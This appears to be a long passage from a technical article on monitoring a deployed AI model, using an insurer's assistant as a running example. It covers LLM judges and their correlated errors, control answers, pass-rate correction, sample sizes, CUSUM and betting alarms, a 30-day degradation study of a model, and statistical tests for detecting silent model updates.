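Some of this agreement may come from errors in MMLU, the benchmark that supplied the questions. If two models both give the true answer to a question whose stored answer is wrong, the analysis counts them as sharing an error. That would affect accurate models most, because faulty questions make up more of their recorded mistakes. Faulty questions are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since the weaker models also agreed far more often than chance.

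When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it scored models less accurate than itself too high because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It scored more accurate models too low because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance as

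*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Unrelated models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

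Those judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The insurer's judge is given the stored answer of £350, so it relies much less on its own knowledge and should share fewer of the model's errors. The findings apply more directly to cases where the insurer has no stored answer and asks a model whether a reply seems right.

Adding judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the truth. A panel of *k* judges is worth an estimated *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured *φ* at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes and even an endless panel worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9%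 of the time, while independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Overall, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so a judge checking a stated excess should do better, but the correlation is more worrying than the low accuracy.

A grader of a different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with purpose-built grading models from two vendors and found that they tended to misgrade the same answers. *C2-Faith* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Three judges looked for errors that researchers had planted in chains of reasoning, and the errors they missed overlapped little. The paper suggests that combining judges could catch more than 98% of the planted errors. But one judge also objected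 to 29.6% of the unaltered chains, and a probe that fails a reply whenever any judge objects would raise all those false alarms.

The insurer can check for contradictions without using a judge. It can ask "What is my excess for water damage?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is my excess for water damage above £200?" If the replies are "£100" and "yes", one of them is wrong, whatever the actual excess is. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies this idea across models and notes that it misses consistent errors. For example, an assistant working from last year's policy would answer "£100" and "no", even if the excess has since changed.

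### Control answers

A judge can also change while the assistant stays the same. If the insurer rents its judge, the owner may update it without notice, and an employee may reword its instructions. Either change can move the pass rate, and the insurer cannot tell from the live results alone which system changed.

The remedy is to keep a set of stored replies, some right and some wrong, that employees have already graded. The probe sends a few of these control answers to the judge at every run. Their text never changes, so changes in the assistant can't affect them. If live scores fall while control scores hold steady, the insurer should look for a fault in the assistant. If control scores move, the judge has changed, and live scores are no longer comparable with the baseline. Controls are also useful for text rules, because someone may edit a rule.

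It is harder to notice a judge becoming more lenient than becoming stricter, because a lower pass rate prompts someone to investigate, while leniency raises the pass rate and can hide a real fault for months. The controls should therefore include wrong answers that are easy to miss, such as a fluent reply that links to the right page but gives the excess as £100. An obviously wrong answer, such as a reply about pet insurance, would only reveal a judge that had deteriorated badly.

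Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the method with a real change of judge, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two judges' average marks differed by less than 0.08 on every criterion, and the new judge's were mostly higher. With 200 controls, and one regraded for every five live items, the program detected the change in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 controls, and one regraded for every 20 live items, it detected the change in only four of the 60. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set. Detection was also slow, taking a median of about 500 live items, or about two days for an insurer that runs ten judged cases an hour.

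A harsher judge lowers the live scores and the control scores together, so either alarm may sound first. If the live alarm does, engineers may start looking for faults in a healthy assistant. Li's program therefore waits for a set number of further items after a live alarm and attributes the alarm to the judge if the controls also sound within that time. With a wait of 300 items, it correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs in which Li had given the judge stricter instructions. In half of those runs the system had also got worse, but "judge" still counted as the correct verdict because nobody can trust the live alarm until the judge is fixed. The insurer then still has to regrade the recent live replies with a judge it trusts. In a separate test with an artificial shift in the marks, a shorter wait and too few controls, the program wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes to the system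 when they came entirely from the judge.

Controls can also miss problems that arise even when the judge has not changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement between a judge and the people whose standards it should apply, and notes that new kinds of case alone can cause it. If the insurer starts selling cover for electric bicycles, the judge may grade replies about batteries poorly while still grading the old controls about burst pipes perfectly. Whenever the insurer adds cases, it should also add human-graded replies to those cases as controls.

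### Correcting the pass rate

Control answers show whether a judge has changed, but to find out how good it is, the insurer has to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀. Employees grade a sample of the assistant's replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the insurer then counts how many right replies the judge accepted and how many wrong ones it rejected. Finding enough wrong replies is the slowest step, because if the assistant is 95% accurate, employees have to read about 2,000 replies to find 100 wrong ones. Writing wrong replies by hand is quicker, but invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

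Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use these two rates, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Solving the earlier equation for the true accuracy gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For the lenient judge, a 94% pass rate becomes (0.94 + 0.4 − 1)/(0.4 + 1 − 1) = 0.34/0.4 = 85%, which is the true rate.

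The result is less exact than it looks because *q*₀ and *q*₁ are estimates. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 live replies, and employees labelled 100 right and 100 wrong replies to measure the two rates. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Grading an unlimited number of live replies would narrow the margin of error only from about 6.5 points to 5, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

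The insurer can raise an alarm without the correction, because a fall from the baseline's 98% to 94% is evidence of a fault as long as the judge's error rates have stayed the same. It needs the correction to work out how many customers are getting wrong answers, which the raw 94% badly understates.

The formula stays accurate when an assistant only makes more of its usual mistakes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of right answers in the labelled sample while keeping the share in the test data fixed, and the average error of the corrected figure remained below 0.7 percentage points. The formula is less reliable when *J* is small, because dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers.

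The formula fails when the kind of mistake changes. Suppose the insurer measured *q*₀ = 0.4 on last spring's wrong replies. Now the document search starts returning the old policy edition, and true accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The judge uses the same search, so it accepts 90% of the wrong replies. The observed pass rate is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 98.5%. From this, the formula gives an accuracy estimate above 95%, so a ten-point fall appears as a small improvement.

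*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the worse one look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model. For the insurer, that means labelling a new sample whenever the rented model changes and not using the old correction in the meantime.

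The human labels can also be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two judging models on 240 answers from a benchmark for invented facts. Using the benchmark's own labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. After reviewers replaced 28 labels they considered mistaken, the scores rose to 95.8% and 98.3%, putting GPT-6 ahead. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to allow for human error when its rate is known, provided that people and the judge make mistakes independently. If an ambiguous table of excesses misleads both the employee and the judge in the same way, the judge's wrong grade is counted as correct, and no calculation on those labels can reveal the error.

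## How many probes it takes to notice a fault

Even with a perfect grader, the insurer tests only a sample of what the assistant does. If a fault affects a small share of requests, or makes every answer slightly less reliable, a short run of probes may look normal while customers get wrong answers. The insurer sends the burst-pipe question every ten minutes. Suppose it also sends one other case midway through each gap, so that it runs a probe every five minutes, or 288 a day.

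### Faults that affect only some requests

Suppose a fault hits a fraction *f* of requests at random and every affected probe fails. One probe misses the fault with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects a fraction *f* of requests, the number of probes, *n*, must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). A routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in its worst hour, which gives two realistic values of *f*. The insurer needs 18 probes over 90 minutes to notice a fault at the 16% rate, and 373 probes over 31 hours at the 0.8% rate.

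An affected request can still get a correct answer. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, points out that Anthropic's 16% counts misrouted requests, not degraded answers. If only one affected request in ten fails its case, *f* is effectively ten times smaller:

| Requests affected | Affected probes that fail | Probes for a 95% chance | Time at one every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | All | 18 | 90 minutes |
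| 16% | One in ten | 186 | 15.5 hours |
| 0.8% | All | 373 | 31 hours |
| 0.8% | One in ten | 3,744 | 13 days |

A fault may also end before any probe hits it. The insurer sends 12 probes an hour, which together have an 88% chance of hitting a 16% fault in that time but only a 9% chance of hitting a 0.8% one. Probing every minute would cut every time in the table to a fifth, at five times the cost.

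These figures assume that the probes are independent, which is often untrue. Many services keep a user on the same server for a session or longer. If 16% of the servers are faulty and the probe stays on one server, it has an 84% chance of never detecting the fault, however many requests it sends. If it moves to a random server once an hour, it still needs 18 moves, so detection takes 18 hours instead of 90 minutes. The insurer can reduce the problem by starting a new session for every probe and using several test customers and network addresses. It should also check whether the system stores replies and reuses them for identical questions, because 100 copies of one stored reply count as only one observation.

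### Small general declines

Now suppose that the assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 92% on all kinds of question. Failures were already happening, so the insurer has to show that they have become more common. It compares two periods, and the number of graded answers it needs in each is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. *z*₁ depends on the rate of false alarms the insurer will tolerate, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. *z*₂ depends on the test's power, the chance that it detects a real change, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The formula then gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060 answers in each period. Collecting that many at 288 a day takes nearly four days.

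The size of the fall matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 answers per period, while detecting a fall to 94% takes about 8,200. A long baseline also helps. If the insurer has far more baseline answers than it needs, the 0.0475 term becomes negligible and the new period needs about 640 answers.

Reusing the same cases in both periods can further reduce the number of probes needed. The formula above assumes that each period draws new questions, so one period may get harder questions by chance. With a fixed set, both periods get the same questions, and results vary only because the assistant may answer a case differently from one run to the next. The formula then uses the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the individual cases instead of the figure calculated from the overall pass rate.

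For example, a set of 100 cases might have 90 that pass 99% of the time and ten hard ones that pass 59% of the time. The overall pass rate is 95%, but the average variance within a case is 0.033 instead of 0.0475. If a fault cuts the hard cases' pass rate to 29%, the overall rate falls to 92%, and the insurer needs about 550 answers in each period to notice it instead of 1,060. This reduction would disappear if all 100 cases had the same pass rate, since no draw of questions would then be harder than another.

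Arnob measured this effect by giving the same 150 school mathematics problems ten times to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at a temperature of 0.7. Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. A rule that treats any gap of 3 points as a change in the model would have flagged 10 of the 45 pairs of runs. A paired statistical test, which compares the runs problem by problem, flagged none. The standard deviation of the ten scores was about 1.7 points, but it would have been about 3 if each run had used 150 new problems.

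The test avoided false alarms, but it was not sensitive. Arnob puts its minimum detectable effect, the smallest change it can reliably find, at 8.15 points with a single run of the 150 problems. Running each problem five times lowers this to 3.6 points, and ten runs of 500 problems lower it to 1.4. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a formal test for the closely related problem of deciding whether a small drop in a model's score is real after engineers make the model cheaper to run.

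Some daily tests of public models are so small that chance can strongly affect the results. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tasks on leading models once a day, for less than $50 a run. In the second half of August 2026, scores changed enough from day to day that the three best models often swapped places. But if two models each pass about 85% of 100 tests, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points. Some of the variation may still reflect real changes in the models. An earlier trial suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days in late July, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July.

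Cases that depend on the same document provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* describes several questions that use one table of revenue figures. A model that misreads the table fails four of them, and counting these as four independent failures makes the result look more certain than it is. The insurer would have the same problem with ten questions about its table of excesses. Ten cases whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent cases, by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges. The simplest remedy is to group the cases by source document and treat each group's average as one result.

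### False alarms

Alerting someone every time a probe fails would catch faults quickly, but it would cause more false alarms than people would tolerate for long. If a healthy assistant fails 1% of these probes by chance, running 288 probes a day would cause about three false alarms a day.

Chance failures also make a fault harder to recognise than to trigger. In 373 probes, a healthy assistant fails 3.7 times on average, and one with the 0.8% fault fails 6.7 times. But a healthy assistant fails seven or more times in about one in twelve sets of 373 probes, so the insurer can't conclude much from seven failures.

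A common solution is to raise an alarm only after three failures in a row. If chance failures are independent, the probability of three in a row at any given point is one in a million, which means about one false alarm every ten years. False alarms will be more frequent in practice, because a brief network problem can easily spoil three consecutive probes. The rule still catches a total breakdown within 15 minutes.

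Waiting for three failures in a row works badly for intermittent faults, because each passing probe resets the count. With the 16% fault, about 17% of probes fail, and a run of three failures takes an average of 21 hours to appear. With the 0.8% fault, it takes about 20 months.

### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, keeps a running total that rises with each failure and falls slightly with each pass. Unlike the three-in-a-row rule, it doesn't discard everything after one good answer. To set it up, the insurer chooses two failure rates, the healthy rate *p*₀ and a worse rate *p*₁ that it wants to detect quickly. They determine an allowance

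*k* = ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)] / ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀)/(*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))].

For a healthy rate of 1% and a target of 10%, *k* is about 0.04. The total starts at zero. The program adds 1 − *k*, or 0.96, after each failed probe and subtracts *k*, or 0.04, after each passed one. If the total would go below zero, the program sets it to zero so that a long healthy period can't hide a later fault. When the total reaches a threshold, here 3, the program raises an alarm.

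| What happens | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | +0.96 | 0.96 |
| 30 passes | −0.96, then held at zero | 0.00 |
| One failure | +0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 passes | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| One failure | +0.96 | 1.76 |
| 6 passes | −0.24 | 1.52 |
| One failure | +0.96 | 2.48 |
| 3 passes | −0.12 | 2.36 |
| One failure | +0.96 | 3.32 (alarm) |

The isolated failure at the start has no lasting effect. The last four failures come within 80 minutes of each other and set off the alarm, although no two are consecutive.

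The next table compares the rules, assuming that chance failures are independent and that every affected probe fails. The times are averages.

| Rule | False alarm in a healthy system | Alarm with the 16% fault | Alarm with the 0.8% fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | Every 8 hours | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Three failures in a row | Every 10 years | 21 hours | 20 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | Every 5 months | 2 hours | 15 days |
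| CUSUM, threshold 4 | Every 4 years | Under 3 hours | 9 weeks |

For the 16% fault, the chart is clearly better than waiting for three failures in a row. Raising its threshold from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays the alarm by less than 40 minutes. The 0.8% fault is harder to detect because it raises the failure rate only to 1.8%, which is below the allowance of 4%, so the total tends to drift back to zero. A second chart with a lower target would detect it sooner, but would also be more sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If the healthy failure rate is 1.5% but the insurer has recorded it as 1%, such a chart will keep raising false alarms.

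The allowance also has to suit each case. A hard case that normally fails half the time would push this total over the threshold within an hour, so the insurer should calculate each case's scores for a failure and a pass from that case's own baseline.

### Watching many cases and looking repeatedly

The insurer may also want a separate test for each topic, so that good results on other topics don't hide a fault in travel insurance. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Straight Talk on Evidence notes, in the context of social programme trials, that 20 tests at the usual 5% level will produce at least one false positive more than half the time, even if there are no real effects. If the tests are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

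The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the tolerance by the number of tests. With 20 topics, each test uses 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But this makes each test less sensitive. In the sample-size formula, *z*₁ rises from 1.96 to 3.02, so each topic needs nearly twice as many answers to detect the same fault. The insurer can reduce the total by testing only a few broad groups, such as home, motor and travel.

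Checking the same test repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose the insurer plans to collect 1,060 answers but checks the result after every 106 and stops as soon as the difference passes the 5% mark. Random variation then has ten chances to cross that mark, and the false alarm rate is about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. One solution is to check only at times set in advance. This works for a monthly report but poorly for an alarm, because a fault can go unnoticed until the next scheduled check.

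Testing by betting lets the insurer check the results after every probe. The program starts with an imaginary stake of £1 and bets that the assistant has got worse. With the same two rates as before, a failure multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 = 0.909. If the assistant is healthy, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches £20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how often the insurer looks. A stake that reaches £20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that something has changed.

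The betting test is closely related to CUSUM, whose total is a rescaled logarithm of the same stake, except that CUSUM never lets the stake fall below £1. Without that floor, a healthy month would shrink the stake to almost nothing, and it would have to recover before the test could detect a new fault. The floor lets CUSUM react quickly to a fault that begins after months of good service, but it also means that CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. An insurer that prefers the betting test can start a new one each week, with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm in each.

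### What a run without failures shows

For some cases, a single failure is serious and a healthy assistant should never fail. Suppose the insurer asks for the neighbour's excess once an hour, and over 30 days the assistant refuses all 720 times. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were *r*, the chance of 720 refusals would be (1 − *r*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/720. The insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.42%, or one in 240.

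Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in *n* independent probes put the failure rate below about 3/*n*. This reverses the earlier calculation for intermittent faults. For a failure rate of 0.8%, the rule gives 3/0.008, or 375 probes, close to the 373 found earlier. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the insurer would need 30,000 refusals in a row, which would take nearly three and a half years at one probe an hour.

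The limit applies only to the inputs the insurer sent, under the conditions in which it sent them. A customer who claims to be the neighbour's carer, or who asks in the middle of a long conversation, is making a different request, and the 720 refusals put no limit on how often that request would succeed.

### LiveNerf's test of a deployed model

LiveNerf, an open-source project, used many of these methods to test the frequent complaint that AI companies quietly make their models worse after launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports the first results. The measurements began on 24 September 2026, about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

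NinjaHawk chose its questions by screening 2,336 from science, general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, asking the model each one four times. The model answered about 93% correctly at the first attempt, and it got about 97% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. NinjaHawk wanted questions that the model sometimes missed, and ended up with a panel of 78. It runs these and 12 control questions every day through a fixed version of Anthropic's coding program, with fixed instructions and grading.

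The first ten days served as the baseline for two later windows:

| Window | Accuracy | Reported change, with standard error | Median tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | – | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points | 594 |

Neither change was larger than its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), and neither came near the threshold NinjaHawk set in advance.

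Each window contains 78 × 10 = 780 answers. With new questions in each window, the standard error of the difference would have been √(0.584 × 0.416/780 + 0.571 × 0.429/780), or 2.5 points. It was 1.8 points because every window used the same 78 questions, so differences in difficulty between questions cancelled. Variance is the square of the standard error, and (1.8/2.5)² is 0.52, so the fixed panel needed only about half as many answers as new questions would have for the same precision.

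The panel was chosen for questions of middling difficulty, but their difficulty still varied a lot, probably because four attempts are too few to measure a pass rate accurately. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one miss in four attempts. The original pool contained many easy questions, so some of the panel's questions are probably much easier than they looked.

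The minimum detectable effect was about 6.6 points per window, or 3.7 standard errors. At the project's 99% confidence threshold, a real fall of that size would trigger a finding roughly 85% of the time, but smaller falls could easily be missed. For the last window, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2. But the panel magnifies small losses of ability. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, a 6.6-point fall on the panel's 78 questions would lower the score on all 2,336 by only about 0.2 points.

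NinjaHawk also ran positive controls, faults introduced on purpose to see whether the test notices them. Opus 5.5 has an effort setting that controls how much reasoning it does before answering, and NinjaHawk lowered it from high:

| Effort | Change in accuracy, with standard error | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |

Accuracy fell in both controls, but neither drop was statistically significant, even at the looser 95% level. These runs had much larger standard errors than the ten-day windows. If the estimates are right, a full window would almost certainly detect a change to low effort, but would detect a change to medium only about 40% of the time. Token counts changed much more clearly in the controls. In the live windows they stayed within about 3% of the baseline, which is better evidence against a hidden cut in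 effort than the accuracy figures are.

In another control, NinjaHawk replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5. Accuracy changed by −3.8 ± 6.3 points, so the scores could not distinguish the two models, although Opus 5 used about 23% fewer tokens. NinjaHawk concludes that nobody should use the test to rule out such a swap. If the true difference is 3.8 points, detecting it with 80% power at the 99% threshold would take about 2,000 answers in each window, or 26 days of the current panel.

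The panel also had faults. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, including two later excluded, eight appeared to have wrong stored answers and about 30 were ambiguous. Selecting questions with middling pass rates probably made this worse, since ambiguous questions often have such rates. A wrong stored answer can reverse the signal, because the model passes only by making the same mistake, which a less able model may do more often. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged so that the windows stayed comparable, documented the problems and analysed how much they affect the results. NinjaHawk has extended the series from 30 days to 45, and it had reached 34 days by 27 October.

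Nerf Bench, another test for such declines, uses a simpler rule: according to its documentation, it raises an alarm after two results outside 90% to 110% of the baseline. This range is easy to understand, but it is not adjusted for how much a score varies by chance. With LiveNerf's baseline of 58.4%, the limits would be 52.6% and 64.2%. A single day's 78 answers have a standard error of about 4 points, so an unchanged model would fall outside the limits on about one day in seven. If the two results had to come on consecutive days, a false alarm would occur roughly every seven or eight weeks. With ten-day averages, the same limits would almost never produce a false alarm.

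The rule would work poorly for the insurer. For an assistant that normally passes 95% of its cases, the lower limit is 85.5% and the upper limit is above 100%. A fall to 92% would never count as a change, no matter how many answers confirmed it, even though the share of wrong answers would have risen by more than half.

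## Detecting a changed model without grading its answers

Grading reduces each reply to a pass or a fail, which is one reason the insurer needs about 1,060 answers per period to detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 92%. Grading usually ignores a reply's length and wording, although they can be informative. In LiveNerf, for instance, lowering the effort setting affected token counts much more clearly than accuracy scores. A program can use this information by comparing new replies with the system's earlier ones, so nobody has to write an answer key.

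Model owners' announcements of changes are incomplete. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one its safety documents describe. OpenAI sends a code called a system fingerprint with its replies. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analysed 69,600 observations of this code, covering six model names over two months, and found that no name pointed to a stable configuration, even when it included a date.

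### Two-sample and permutation tests

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of observations could plausibly come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. Suppose the insurer sends the burst-pipe question four times last week and four times this week, and counts the words in each reply:

| Period | Words per reply | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Last week | 41, 44, 46, 52 | 45.75 |
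| This week | 49, 53, 55, 58 | 53.75 |

The averages differ by 8 words. A permutation test calculates the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. In that case, the labels "last week" and "this week" are arbitrary, and each of the 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four is equally likely. Four of them give a gap of at least 8 words: the real division, the one that swaps the 49 and the 52, and the same two with the labels reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

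With 50 replies in each group, there are about 10²⁹ ways to divide the replies, so a program tries perhaps 1,000 at random. The test works however reply lengths vary, but it assumes that the replies would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. That may be untrue if one group comes from noon and the other from three in the morning, because other customers' traffic affects the output. The insurer should therefore compare samples from the same hours.

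The test can detect only changes that affect what it measures. Average output length would reveal that a model had become wordier, but not that it had started writing "£100" in place of "£350".

### From the ChatGPT study to model equality testing

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an informal version of this comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions, graded most of the answers, and counted how often each model's two versions disagreed. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. The drop in accuracy understates the change because the June version corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

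Some changed answers are normal, because the same version of a model can give different answers to the same question. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The 27% is evidence that the model changed because it is much larger than either of those figures.

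Chen and colleagues already knew that they were comparing different versions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a formal test for customers who don't know. It compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and scores each pair by the number of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between two samples is then

average score within sample 1 + average score within sample 2 − 2 × average score between samples.

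If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the distance is close to zero. If the model has changed, replies tend to resemble their own sample more than the other one, and the distance grows. A permutation test can then give the p-value. This distance is one form of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistical measure.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, ten times each, in at most 50 tokens. They altered the models by storing their weights with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run, or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the output. The test detected these changes with a median power of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

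They then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve a model, in summer 2024. The endpoints offered four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so Gao and colleagues could run the originals themselves. Eleven endpoints differed from the originals, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. If the insurer rents a closed model, it has no published weights to run, but it can compare new outputs with a sample it collected earlier.

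### Log probability tracking

A one-dollar audit becomes expensive if the insurer repeats it every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using the log probabilities that some services return with each token. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave a possible next token.

Log probabilities carry far more information than the text. Suppose a token has a probability of 50%. Estimating that from the text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 2,500 replies, because each reply shows only whether the token appeared. The log probability gives that probability from a single reply, apart from small fluctuations caused by rounding.

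The method sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates, usually between five and 20 of them. It repeats the request, say ten times in each period, and averages each candidate's log probability to smooth out the fluctuations. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, the program gives it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic *S* is the average absolute difference between the two periods. An invented example with three candidates shows the calculation:

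| Possible next token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "The" | −1.90 | −1.80 | 0.10 |
| "X" | −3.00 | −3.08 | 0.08 |

Here *S* is 0.30/3 = 0.10. The program then shuffles the replies between the two periods many times and recalculates *S* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* of at least 0.10.

A meaningless prompt can reveal a change in how a model answers insurance questions. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters nearly all of its weights, which also affects its responses to prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change.

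To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are trained further on between one and 512 example conversations. Others have a fraction of their weights removed, from about 0.1% upwards, or random noise added to the weights. They applied the benchmark to five open models and compared three methods by AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

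| Method | Average AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Graded answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap heavily, so log probability tracking may be no more accurate than the graded questions, but it costs over 2,000 times less. It was also better at detecting small changes. When the researchers removed weights, it scored at least 0.9 with about one weight in 1,000 missing. To reach that score, the algebra questions needed one in 16 weights to be missing, and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights very little.

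The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. An insurer that wants an answer within the hour would have to send all ten at once, which would still cost less than $2 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten companies, sending "x" every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights. No company confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

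The field study was far less sensitive than the laboratory tests. To avoid false alarms, the team counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical candidate token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. A single step of extra training, which the method could often detect in the laboratory, would probably produce an *S* well below 1.0. OpenAI's 19 endpoints could therefore still have had small updates, even though the study flagged no changes there.

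The main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) did. If the insurer's rented model is not among them, the insurer needs a method that works from text alone.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting a changed model without grading its answers. B3IT looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, and sends them at temperature zero or close to it.

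The effect of a small change on such a prompt follows from how a model picks a token. The model gives every token a raw score. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by a gap *g*, the leading token's probability at temperature *T* is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.02, a tiny amount:

| Prompt | Temperature | Leading token before | Leading token after |
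|---|---|---|---|
| Border input (gap 0) | 1 | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Border input (gap 0) | 0.01 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
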